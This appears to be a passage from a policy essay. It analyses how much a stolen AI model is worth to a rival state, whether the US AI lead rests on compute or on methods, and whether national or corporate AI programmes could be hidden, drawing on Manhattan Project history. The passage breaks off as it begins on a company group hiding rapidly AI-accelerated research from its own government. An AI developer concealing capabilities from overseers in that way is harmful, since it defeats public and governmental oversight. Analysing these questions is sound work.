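It is common to argue that a stolen model matters little because it will be out of date within months. To test this, suppose that a developer keeps a model internal for $m$ months before releasing it, that a rival's own models reach the same level $L$ months after the release, and that the rival steals the model when it is $a$ months old. The stolen model is then better than anything the rival could have built for

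$$V = m + L - a \ \text{months}.$$

If $m$ is 3 and $L$ is 7, a rival that steals the model on the day it is finished gains ten months. It gains seven months if it steals the model at release, and one month if it does so six months after the release. Delaney and Acharya also argue, without these calculations, that a thief can reach the frontier only by taking models while they are still internal.

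Slow connections use up this time. If a thief starts copying a three-terabyte file on the day the model is finished, and all of it has to go out at 1 megabit per second, the transfer takes about nine of the ten months. So limiting connection speed can be worthwhile even if nobody detects the theft.

Recent experience suggests that $L$ can be very short. Raschka found a 64-day gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's open-weight equivalent, so a spy who had stolen Fable 5.1 at the start of that gap would have had about two months before anyone could download a comparable model for free.

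A thief may, however, want a model for only one skill, such as hacking. In July's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got only about 60% as far as the strongest American models, so a stolen American model would have been a large improvement for a state that cared mainly about hacking.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that some researchers think even this advantage is smaller than it looks, because smaller, openly available models might already be able to do much of what Mythos could. Part of their evidence is work by the security company AISLE on particular software flaws that Anthropic had highlighted. The July test instead measured a long attack from beginning to end, which is probably closer to what an intelligence service needs.

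The benefits of a theft can also outlast the model's lead. A software flaw that a stolen model finds stays useful until someone patches it. (Lohn notes that the companies' backlogs of thousands of unpatched flaws are worth stealing in themselves.) Faster research has a lasting effect too. If the stolen model makes the thief's research $s$ times as fast for $V$ months, the thief gains

$$(s - 1)V$$

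months of progress, which it keeps after the model is obsolete. With a speed-up of 1.3 for seven months, that is about two months. If $s$ were 2, it would be seven months, as long as the whole lead. This is an upper limit, because the thief's own models would have helped more and more over the same period, and because faster ideas still need chips to test them. But it means that the familiar argument about stolen models going out of date gets weaker as AI takes over more of the research.

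The argument also depends on the theft happening only once. A spy who keeps access to a developer's systems can take each new model as it appears, so it doesn't matter much that the old ones lose their value.

Successfully protecting the rest of the lead would also make the weights a more attractive target. The August report notes that when a developer checks its customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, stealing the file becomes a better option by comparison. If those measures worked and the American lead grew to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, $L$ would grow with it. A file stolen on the day of release would give China a year or two of progress instead of a few months.

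## Working out which component the lead rests on

A state can't guard everything equally well, so it needs to know which loss would reduce its lead most. One way to find out is to estimate, for each component, how much of the lead would remain if the rival obtained that component tomorrow and nothing else changed. The less that would remain, the more the lead rests on that component.

Weights are the easiest component to assess. A rival with the leader's weight file and enough chips to run it has the leader's present capability, so the lead disappears. It returns when the leader finishes its next model, because the rival still has its old chips, methods and data. The size of the new lead depends on those three components, and comparing them takes some arithmetic.

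### A lead measured in effective compute

Suppose the leader has $R_C$ times the rival's compute and methods that are $R_A$ times as efficient. On both sides, compute grows by a factor of $g_C$ a year and efficiency by a factor of $g_A$. The rival then reaches the leader's present effective compute after

$$T = 12 \, \frac{\ln(R_C \, R_A)}{\ln(g_C \, g_A)} \ \text{months}.$$

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and efficiency two- to sixfold. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

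Now take a leader with eight times the rival's compute and a six-month lead in methods. At threefold a year, six months of progress is a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. (Eight is a realistic figure for compute. At the end of 2025, the American companies whose chips Epoch AI could trace owned 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and China had about 1.8 million.) The leader is then about 11.6 months ahead. The table shows what would be left of that, and of the lead of a second state whose methods are ten times as efficient as its rival's:

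| What the rival obtains | Methods 1.7 times as efficient | Methods 10 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.6 months | 19.4 months |
| The methods and data | 9.2 months | 9.2 months |
| Equal compute | 2.4 months | 10.2 months |

In the first case, losing the methods shortens the lead by 2.4 months, and losing the compute advantage shortens it by 9.2 months. In the second, the methods matter slightly more than compute. The methods matter more whenever $R_A$ is greater than $R_C$, which here means when they are more than eight times as efficient. For given values of $R_C$ and $R_A$, the growth rates affect the length of the lead but not which component matters more.

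A six-month lead in methods adds only 2.4 months because the rival's compute is growing as well as its methods. With both growing, the rival makes up a factor of 1.7 in 2.4 months.

Methods and data share a row because the usual measures of efficiency don't separate them. In the small-scale experiments described earlier, Patel and Han attributed about two-thirds of the efficiency gain between 2019 and 2025 to data. If the same split applied to the gap between two countries, data would account for 1.6 of the 2.4 months and methods for 0.8.

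The calculation assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that a method has the same value at every scale, that both sides keep improving at the same pace, and that the rival can immediately use whatever it obtains. The last assumption overstates how quickly the rival would benefit, especially from compute, because a state that received millions of chips tomorrow would still have to install them and spend months on training. The calculation also uses national totals, although no country puts all its chips into one model.

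### How fast efficiency has grown

The threefold rate is a historical estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the halving time for training compute, given earlier as eight months, was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

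Ho has since pointed out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the model behind this estimate assumed all laboratories had equally good methods and data at any given time, which is clearly false. The assumption is a particular problem for measuring how far one country's methods are ahead of another's. A critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

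Ho collected other estimates of efficiency gains, with error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own best guess, which includes work done after pretraining, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of two- to fiftyfold. Ho also gives a reason to doubt such a high figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the later model would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different.

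Estimates that agree may be measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Ho's rate with two others, a fourfold yearly gain suggested by Anthropic's chief executive and a threefold yearly gain from a study of prices. All three imply that costs halve every six to eight months. But the price study covers the cost of running models, and the essay attributes most of that gain to distillation.

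The next table repeats the first calculation, with eight times the compute and a six-month lead in methods, for different rates of progress:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Whole lead | Left if the rival gets the methods and data | Left if the rival gets equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12.6 months | 10.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 3-fold | 11.6 months | 9.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 10-fold | 9.9 months | 6.4 months | 3.5 months |
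| 50-fold | 8.8 months | 4.5 months | 4.3 months |

Faster progress makes a six-month lead in methods more valuable, but it also lets the rival make up for missing chips sooner. Compute matters more than methods in every row, though only slightly in the last. The result therefore holds even if the rate of progress is very uncertain, provided that the lead in methods is about six months.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

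A method's value seems to depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated, a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for improvements that the group didn't test, such as better data, brings the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

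Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared models of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the amount of compute in use in 2023 gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and the quantity of training data, which also matters more at large scale, adds a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the explained gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The explained gain is a factor of 3,360, leaving a factor of 6.5 still missing.

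Ho and colleagues had looked for this kind of effect and found it negligible. But they used data from published models, in which compute rises with date, so it was hard to tell whether a gain came from newer methods or larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments, which can better separate the two, but their largest model had only 29 million weights. Their main result depends on extending a trend across about five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI notes of an earlier version of the study. The experiments are good evidence that some important methods work better at scale, but much weaker evidence of the size of the improvement.

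This matters for the removal test because a rival with less compute would get less out of the same stolen method. Suppose that the efficiency of the methods is proportional to $C^{\gamma}$, where $C$ is the compute in use. Once both sides have the same methods, the leader's advantage in effective compute is

$$R_C^{\,1+\gamma}.$$

If the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, $\gamma$ is about 0.3, and an eightfold advantage in chips becomes a fifteenfold advantage in effective compute. Part of the threefold yearly gain then comes from growing compute, so a six-month lead in methods multiplies effective compute by only 1.4. The whole lead would be 13.3 months, and 12.0 of them would remain after the rival had taken every method. This value of $\gamma$ is only illustrative, but any value above zero makes more of the lead rest on compute and less on methods.

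*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a more extreme case. With $K$ for capability, $A$ for the quality of the methods and $T$ for training compute,

$$K = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

If a rival's methods are already good enough for its chips, so that $A$ is at least as large as $T$, better methods add nothing until it gets more chips.

The paper also suggests a reason for caution, as developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for methods to suit ever larger models. A country short of chips has a strong reason to look for methods that work well with less compute. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Chinese laboratories doing well with less compute by being more efficient. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models' answers, but analysts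 told Fortune that this was not the only explanation for Chinese progress.

The result also depends on the rival's starting point. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that recent transformers, which divide their weights into specialised blocks, are improving by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but that their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. China's laboratories already use the newer design, so measuring progress against old models exaggerates what they could gain by stealing current American methods.

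### What drives progress and what separates rivals

Several recent studies try to divide AI progress among compute, methods and data. The largest is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, who compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They modelled each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning as

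$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{company}} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the score, $C$ is the training compute, $\delta$ covers progress that all developers shared, $\nu$ covers a company's own advantage, and $\varepsilon$ covers the rest.

By one estimate, compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. In the same analysis, the measure of performance rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the companies' own methods 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 performed worse than expected for its compute and developer.

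That doesn't mean compute accounts for 80% to 90% of a lead. The best model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, which explains much of the difference between 2023 and 2025. But compute grew in China too, and growth that both countries share gives neither an advantage. The same is true of shared progress in methods, which Mertens and colleagues estimate at a factor of 7.5.

For a lead, the term for each company is more informative. The published coefficients imply that OpenAI used its compute about

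$$10^{(0.805 - 0.282)/0.789} \approx 4.6$$

times as efficiently as DeepSeek. Together with eight times the compute, this would put the leader 16 months ahead. But the figure is very uncertain. OpenAI's coefficient can't be told apart from zero. Separately, the study had to rely on outside estimates of the size of large closed models. The study also leaves out reasoning models, and its company term includes data and distillation as well as methods.

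Data may account for much of what looks like better methods. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers mainly increased the size of their models and data sets between 2022 and 2024, although new designs and training methods have since begun to matter more. Epoch AI finds much of this case plausible and gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained on a larger model's outputs. It kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A study that measured only compute and test scores would count this as a gain in efficiency, even though it depended on somebody else having trained the larger model first.

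Patel and Han's experiments favoured data, but they warn against concluding that work on methods was unimportant. They think it mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable, because it stopped big training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Without such methods, a state with many chips might be unable to use most of them, so compute and algorithms are less separable than the formula suggests.

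### The case for compute

Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI. It describes better algorithms as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements. It also gains more from each improvement because it can apply it to more chips. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as AI models do more of the research.

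If this is right, the removal test above understates the importance of compute, because the leader could replace stolen methods faster than the rival could find new ones. If the speed of research is proportional to the square root of compute, a rival with an eighth of the leader's compute does research 2.8 times slower. In a year in which the leader's efficiency triples, the rival's would grow by a factor of only about 1.5. A leader whose methods were all stolen would therefore have a new 1.7-fold advantage in efficiency after about nine months, as long as the new methods didn't leak too. It would have no comparable way to recover a lost advantage in compute.

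The weak point is the link between compute and research speed. Scher notes that it is not publicly established how much a shortage of compute slows frontier research. As with distillation, the conclusion also suits Anthropic's campaign for export controls. The company cites a study that estimates the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under stricter controls.

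### The case for breakthroughs

Aschenbrenner estimates in Situational Awareness that well-guarded methods could be worth ten to a hundred times as much compute. If so, breakthroughs would matter more than chips. He expected the gap in methods to widen once laboratories stopped publishing. If American methods were a hundred times as efficient, the leader in the example would be almost 30 months ahead, and losing the methods would shorten that lead by 20 months.

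He also expected developers to run out of useful text to train on. He thought more compute would then not produce a better model, and that developers would need a new approach, such as learning by trial and error or from data that models generate. A rival without the new approach could not improve its models however many chips it had, so $R_A$ would in effect be infinite.

Part of this came true. Reasoning models were a new approach of roughly the kind he described, and their gains did not depend on finding more text. But DeepSeek had a competitive reasoning model about four months after OpenAI released its first. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 may be another such advance, if it came from methods rather than chips or data. It's too early to know how long others will need to match it.

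Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap in methods is small because the secrets leaked, as he had warned. The removal test can't settle this, because it measures what a leader would lose now and doesn't show how large the lead in methods would have become under better security. A government could therefore find that its methods contribute little to its lead and still have good reason to protect future ones.

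### The case that ideas spread too widely

A third group doubts that controlling any single component can preserve a lead. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that innovation now happens in many countries at once and spreads through open-weight models and the people who adapt them. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers have built more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. In this view, export controls can delay China without determining which country leads.

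Such spreading reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute the major developers needed to reach one modest test score fell 50-fold over the period they studied. A state that mainly wants to keep rivals from ever reaching a particular capability, such as finding software flaws, can't expect any head start to last long.

The article's argument is less convincing when applied to the frontier. If methods spread quickly, $R_A$ falls towards 1 and the lead shrinks to what compute alone provides, which in the example is still 9.2 months. Chips then account for a larger share of the lead. The article's evidence is also mostly about whose models people use rather than who has the best one.

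### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 fall between four and nine months. On Epoch AI's index of test scores, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI estimated the lead at eight months in the spring. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, put it at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

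Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July, though perhaps by less than the first headlines suggested. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and thought the gap was smaller in post-training than in pretraining. By September, Western experts generally estimated the gap at around six months, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). The shortest recent figure is Raschka's 93 days for open-weight models in early December.

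The lead is larger in some skills. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models in October. When UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never ran code of its own choosing. The best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

A widely quoted figure for the gap between the best American and Chinese models, 2.7%, doesn't show how long China would need to close it. The Next Web (2026) reports the figure as a Stanford University finding for March. It comes from Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, on which the American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese one 1,464. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so a percentage of the score means very little. On the usual chess-style scale, a difference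 of 39 points means that users prefer the American model only about 56% of the time.

All these estimates, CAISI's included, miss whatever each side is holding back. If American companies keep a model for $h_{\text{US}}$ months before releasing it and Chinese companies keep theirs for $h_{\text{CN}}$, a measured lead of $L$ months corresponds to a true lead of

$$L + h_{\text{US}} - h_{\text{CN}}.$$

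If the measured lead were seven months, the American delay three months and the Chinese delay one month, the true lead would be nine months. If the Chinese delay were longer than the American one, the true lead would be shorter than the measured lead. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good models that it keeps private.

### What the measured lead implies

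The size of the lead gives a rough check on the competing views. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, having eight times the compute should by itself put the United States 9.2 months ahead. If it grows fiftyfold, as Ho's best guess for efficiency implies, the lead should be 6.4 months. The measured average of seven months falls between the two, so a large American advantage in methods is unlikely. If American methods were also ten times as efficient as China's, the United States would be 13 to 19 months ahead, and that lead could be hidden only if American developers delayed releasing their models for much longer than Chinese developers did.

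DeepSeek's own figures also give no sign that Chinese methods are far behind. Its V4-Pro needed about a fiftieth as much compute for pretraining as Grok 4 needed for all its training. Yet CAISI estimates that V4-Pro matches the best American models of about August 2025, a month after Grok 4 came out. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, the nine months between the two models would explain only a factor of 2.3. The comparison is crude, because the figure for Grok 4 includes later stages of training and the one for DeepSeek doesn't, and distillation may have saved DeepSeek a lot of work.

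National totals could be misleading here because American chips are divided among several competing laboratories and many customers, so the advantage in any one training run may be smaller than eightfold. If it were only threefold, methods and data would have to supply a factor of 1.6 to produce a seven-month lead at fifteenfold annual growth, or about 30% of the lead. On present evidence, then, the American lead rests mostly on compute, which is the component outsiders can measure best and a rival finds hardest to copy. Strict secrecy about current methods would therefore protect only the smaller part of the lead.

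The lead also depends on what China gets from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate China's home-grown capabilities from those it derives from American sources, including smuggled chips, distillation, purchased practice tasks and espionage. They ask how large the gap would be if these inputs changed, in effect applying the removal test to China.

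New American restrictions may soon show how much the lead depends on compute. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects this to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed, and a six-month gap would grow to about 12 months within a year. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives a smaller figure of up to nine months for Chinese models in general. If Chinese laboratories lose that access and the gap hardly changes, the case that the lead rests on compute will look much weaker.

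## Whether a whole national programme could be kept secret

The American lead seems to rest mostly on compute, the component that outsiders can see best. A state that wants to keep its whole programme secret therefore has to decide how much compute it will give up for secrecy. The most drastic option is to conceal the programme's existence from other states. The state could instead run the programme openly, in data centres that anyone can photograph, and conceal how good its best models are. Or a small group inside a well-known company could keep the secret, perhaps even from its own government.

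### A covert project

A covert project has to hide its buildings, electricity use, chips and staff from foreign intelligence services, which means hiding them from almost everyone at home too. Electricity use may not be the hardest of these to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much.

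Getting the chips would be harder if other states were watching for them. *Introducing Plan A* describes the AI Futures Project's scenario of an agreement between the United States and China, under which the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, discussing the same plan, estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that a state could declare. Both figures assume that the two governments cooperate. Without such an agreement, smugglers have probably moved about 3% of the world's AI compute to China.

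With so few chips, the project would be slow. In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open questions that followed the scenario, the group estimates how compute affects the speed of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Its best guess is that a tenth of the research compute would make the explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If speed is proportional to compute raised to a power $\alpha$, as in the earlier calculation, then $\alpha = \log_{10} 6 \approx 0.78$. The scenario's covert project, with 500,000 H100-equivalents, would have about a thirty-fifth of the leading developer's compute. It would therefore be

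$$35^{0.78} \approx 16$$

times slower, with a range of about 7 to 25. It would need more than a year to make the progress that the leading developer made in a month. This stretches a guess about tenfold differences to a larger one, and it ignores any methods that leak to the project.

A covert national programme would serve the leading state very badly, because the state would give up most of its lead to hide the rest. A covert programme makes more sense for a state that is breaking an agreement, since the declared developers may be holding back under that agreement. It could also suit a state that wants one capability and doesn't mind getting it late.

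A person would probably be the first to give away a secret national programme. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the most effective ways to find covert projects. He also thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace.

Building a large model takes many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts the contributors whom developers credited by name: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would know something, such as builders and suppliers. If each person has a 0.1% chance of giving away the secret in a given year (the made-up rate used earlier), the chance of at least one leak that year is 25% for a team the size of GPT-4's and 71% for one the size of Gemini's.

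Other governments could try to raise that rate. Scher suggests copying the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The state running the project could lower the rate by employing a small group of people, vetting them and keeping them under surveillance. Keeping the group small will get easier as AI systems do more of the work.

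Nuclear history suggests that a secret site can escape inspectors for years. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviews the inspection system meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly built a bomb despite the inspections, but every programme the inspectors missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Governments later strengthened the system, and Baker finds no known major failure since, though an undiscovered one would not be in the record. A covert AI project may be harder to stop in time, because it needs no uranium and could finish sooner.

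### How separate signals add up

A rival intelligence service doesn't depend on a single source. It might hear from an informant, notice an unexplained electricity load, trace purchases of specialised equipment or intercept messages. If signal $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of exposing the project in a year, and the signals are independent, the chance of exposure within $t$ years is

$$1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)^t.$$

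If each of four signals independently has a 30% chance per year of exposing the project, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.7^4 = 76\%$ in one year and $1 - 0.7^8 = 94\%$ in two. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often these signals would expose an AI project. But several fairly weak signals can together make long-term secrecy unlikely.

In practice the signals would not be independent, because they share causes, the most important of which is probably the quality of the project's security. Suppose that half of all covert projects are well guarded and half are careless, and that each signal has a 10% chance of exposing a well-guarded project and a 50% chance of exposing a careless one. The average chance is still 30%, but a project that escapes one signal is more likely to be well guarded, and so more likely to escape the others. In the extreme case,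 all four signals depend on the same event, such as a defector handing over the project's files, and count as only one.

| How the signals are related | Exposed within one year | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76% | 94% | 99.9% |
| All depend on the quality of security | 64% | 78% | 94% |
| All depend on the same event | 30% | 51% | 83% |

In the middle row, nearly all the projects still hidden after two years are well guarded. A rival that has found several careless projects therefore shouldn't conclude that it would have found every project.

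Signals can also strengthen one another. An odd electricity load may mean little until an informant names the same town. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that concealment itself takes people, since a state that builds underground or underwater needs specialist contractors, each of whom is another possible source.

A shared source can also make a false alarm look well supported. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials cited several accounts of mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim depended mainly on one informant, who later admitted inventing it.

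### The Manhattan Project

People who imagine a secret national AI programme often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The head of the American wartime censorship office called the project the "best-kept single secret of the war", according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. About 130,000 people were involved, and most didn't know what they were making.

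The Manhattan Project kept its enormous sites out of the news partly by asking newspapers not to cover them. At Hanford, in Washington state, the government moved about 1,200 residents off their land to make room for plutonium factories. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the officer in charge, Colonel Franklin Matthias, made a deal with the newspapers that they would not write about the site.

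Even so, a lot of information about the Manhattan Project leaked. The project's official history, quoted in Los Alamos Daily Post's *A Secrecy Sieve*, records investigations of more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943. Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* reports that some of the leaks were in church sermons. The historian Alex Wellerstein, cited by History News Network, says it was something of an "open secret" in Washington that the army was working on an atomic weapon.

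The Soviet Union learned of the American bomb project partly from the silence of American and British scientists. In 1940 the physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague reported that uranium can split without any outside trigger. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, says the lack of any American response helped to convince the Soviets that the United States was developing a bomb. Flyorov also noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, as early as 1941 according to *The dog that did not bark* (2009), a blog post about the episode. Neither account is a scholarly history, but the outline is well known.

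The Soviets learned from Flyorov's inference only that a secret probably existed. They got its content from spies. *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, an article on a historian's website, says that Stalin had dozens of spies in Britain, the United States and Canada. One was John Cairncross, who worked for a British minister and began copying secret documents after Moscow sent a questionnaire on the subject in the summer of 1941. Klaus Fuchs later passed on the design of the plutonium bomb from inside Los Alamos, and the Soviets copied it for their first bomb.

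The hidden sites are the part of this history that applies least to AI. An agreement with newspaper editors wouldn't stop satellite companies from selling pictures to anyone. Epoch AI calls the Manhattan Project comparison "somewhat inapt" because a project on the scale of today's AI data centres is much harder to hide. The atomic bomb was also a new kind of weapon that nobody outside the project had seen, whereas AI companies already sell their models to the public. A leading state can therefore hide how far it has got, but not that it is working on AI. A rival would also learn less from missing papers than Flyorov did, for the reasons given earlier.

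Espionage is the part of the atomic bomb comparison that applies best to AI, and spies could do more damage today. Soviet scientists who had the stolen drawings still had to find uranium and build factories, and they tested their bomb eight years after Moscow's questionnaire. A thief can use stolen weights as soon as he has chips to run them. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make spies more important because it will flood other sources with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure.

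### A known programme of unknown ability

If a state accepts that rivals will see its data centres, it can keep using nearly all its compute and hide only its methods and how capable its best models are. Rivals will find these harder to uncover than the data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that a state acting alone can follow the broad shape of another's activities, such as its investment in chips and power, but can't reliably learn in detail what the chips are computing.

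The first sign of an unusually good model would probably be something it did, such as solving a famous problem, or a remark by someone who had used it. Information also leaks through employees who speak publicly about their work and through companies' filings with securities regulators.

This kind of secrecy slows a state less than a covert project does. The state loses revenue from the models it holds back, and strict security slows research. The state might also want more secure buildings. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They say a US national project would need a new data centre with security built in from the start, and warn that American sites rely on Chinese suppliers for key components.

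A site like Abilene takes around two years to build. A state with a seven-month lead couldn't pause its best work for that long, so it would have to continue in less secure buildings until the site was ready. Harris and Harris think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and that until this changes "there is no lead for us to lose". Their evidence comes largely from unnamed insiders, and their company, Gladstone AI, works on AI and national security, so it has an interest in governments taking the threat seriously. If they are right, though, the programme would be hiding its capabilities mainly from the public.

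A rival without such spies could be badly wrong about the lead. Take the earlier example, in which the leader has eight times the rival's compute and effective compute grows fifteenfold a year on both sides. Suppose the rival assumes that both sides' methods are equally efficient and that both put the same share of their chips into frontier AI. It will then estimate the lead at 9.2 months. If it has miscounted the leader's hardware by a factor of 1.4, that estimate will be off by only about 1.5 months. Mistakes about what it can't see matter much more:

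| What the rival doesn't know | True lead | Rival's error |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's methods are 10 times as efficient | 19.4 months | 10.2 months too low |
| The leader's methods are 3 times as efficient | 14.1 months | 4.9 months too low |
| The leader's methods are a third as efficient | 4.3 months | 4.9 months too high |
| The leader puts only a quarter as large a share of its chips into frontier AI | 3.1 months | 6.1 months too high |

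The rival can test each model the leader releases, work out roughly how efficient the leader's methods were, and correct its estimate. If the leader stops releasing models, the rival's uncertainty grows. Efficiency grows two- to sixfold a year by the estimate used earlier, so after one year without a release the highest plausible value would be three times the lowest, a gap equivalent to 4.9 months of lead. After two years it would be nine times the lowest, equivalent to 9.7 months.

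American officials overestimated Germany's progress towards a nuclear weapon and underestimated the Soviet Union's. They hurried to build a bomb partly because they feared that Germany was close to one, and learned towards the end of the war that it was not. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence from 1942 to 1949, examines why the effort against the Soviet Union failed "so badly, so completely". It treats assumptions about the quality of German and Soviet science as one possible reason. Analysts who can't see a rival's AI methods may likewise rely on their general opinion of its scientists.

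### Telling the rival or leaving it to guess

A leader might reduce these errors by disclosing how far ahead it is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the risk that other states will start a preventive war because they think the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. It recommends that American policymakers show restraint, and argues that making adversaries more confident that the United States would not trample them might be enough to prevent war.

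Secrecy may also invite more spying. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that states have a strong incentive to monitor how close their rivals are to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). When a leader discloses less, its rivals have more to gain from a spy inside its laboratories.

The main argument for secrecy is that the truth might frighten a rival more than uncertainty does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, as the United States was prepared to do in the Cuban missile crisis. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, so a government whose systems were doing so would have a strong reason to hide it. The paper also gives several reasons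 to doubt that AI would lead to a preventive war, including that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Another argument for secrecy is that disclosure can help a rival catch up, as OpenAI's first reasoning model probably helped DeepSeek.

Which argument is stronger depends on the actual size of the lead. If it is smaller than the rival fears, disclosure calms the rival and the leader loses little. The measured American lead of four to nine months may be smaller than a nervous government might imagine. If the lead is much larger than the rival thinks, disclosure corrects the rival's estimate but could cause the panic it was meant to prevent.

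A leader can't easily get the benefits of both disclosure and secrecy by disclosing small leads and hiding large ones, because its rival would learn to treat silence as a sign of a large lead. The leader would have to choose a policy early and keep to it.

The rival must also believe what it hears, and a leader that wants to seem harmless has a strong incentive to understate its progress. Harack and colleagues think that states could check rules about what data centres compute within a few years, if they made a serious effort. One scheme combines special monitoring hardware in data centres with a jointly checked site that could analyse the results without revealing private information. A leader could then prove some facts about its declared chips without handing over its methods, but it could still have a better model at an undeclared site.

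### A secret group inside a company

A company could also keep its best work secret from everyone outside a small group. The company, its data centres and most of its products would be publicly known, but it might hide from competitors, the public, most of its employees and even its government that AI systems had begun to speed up its research enormously.

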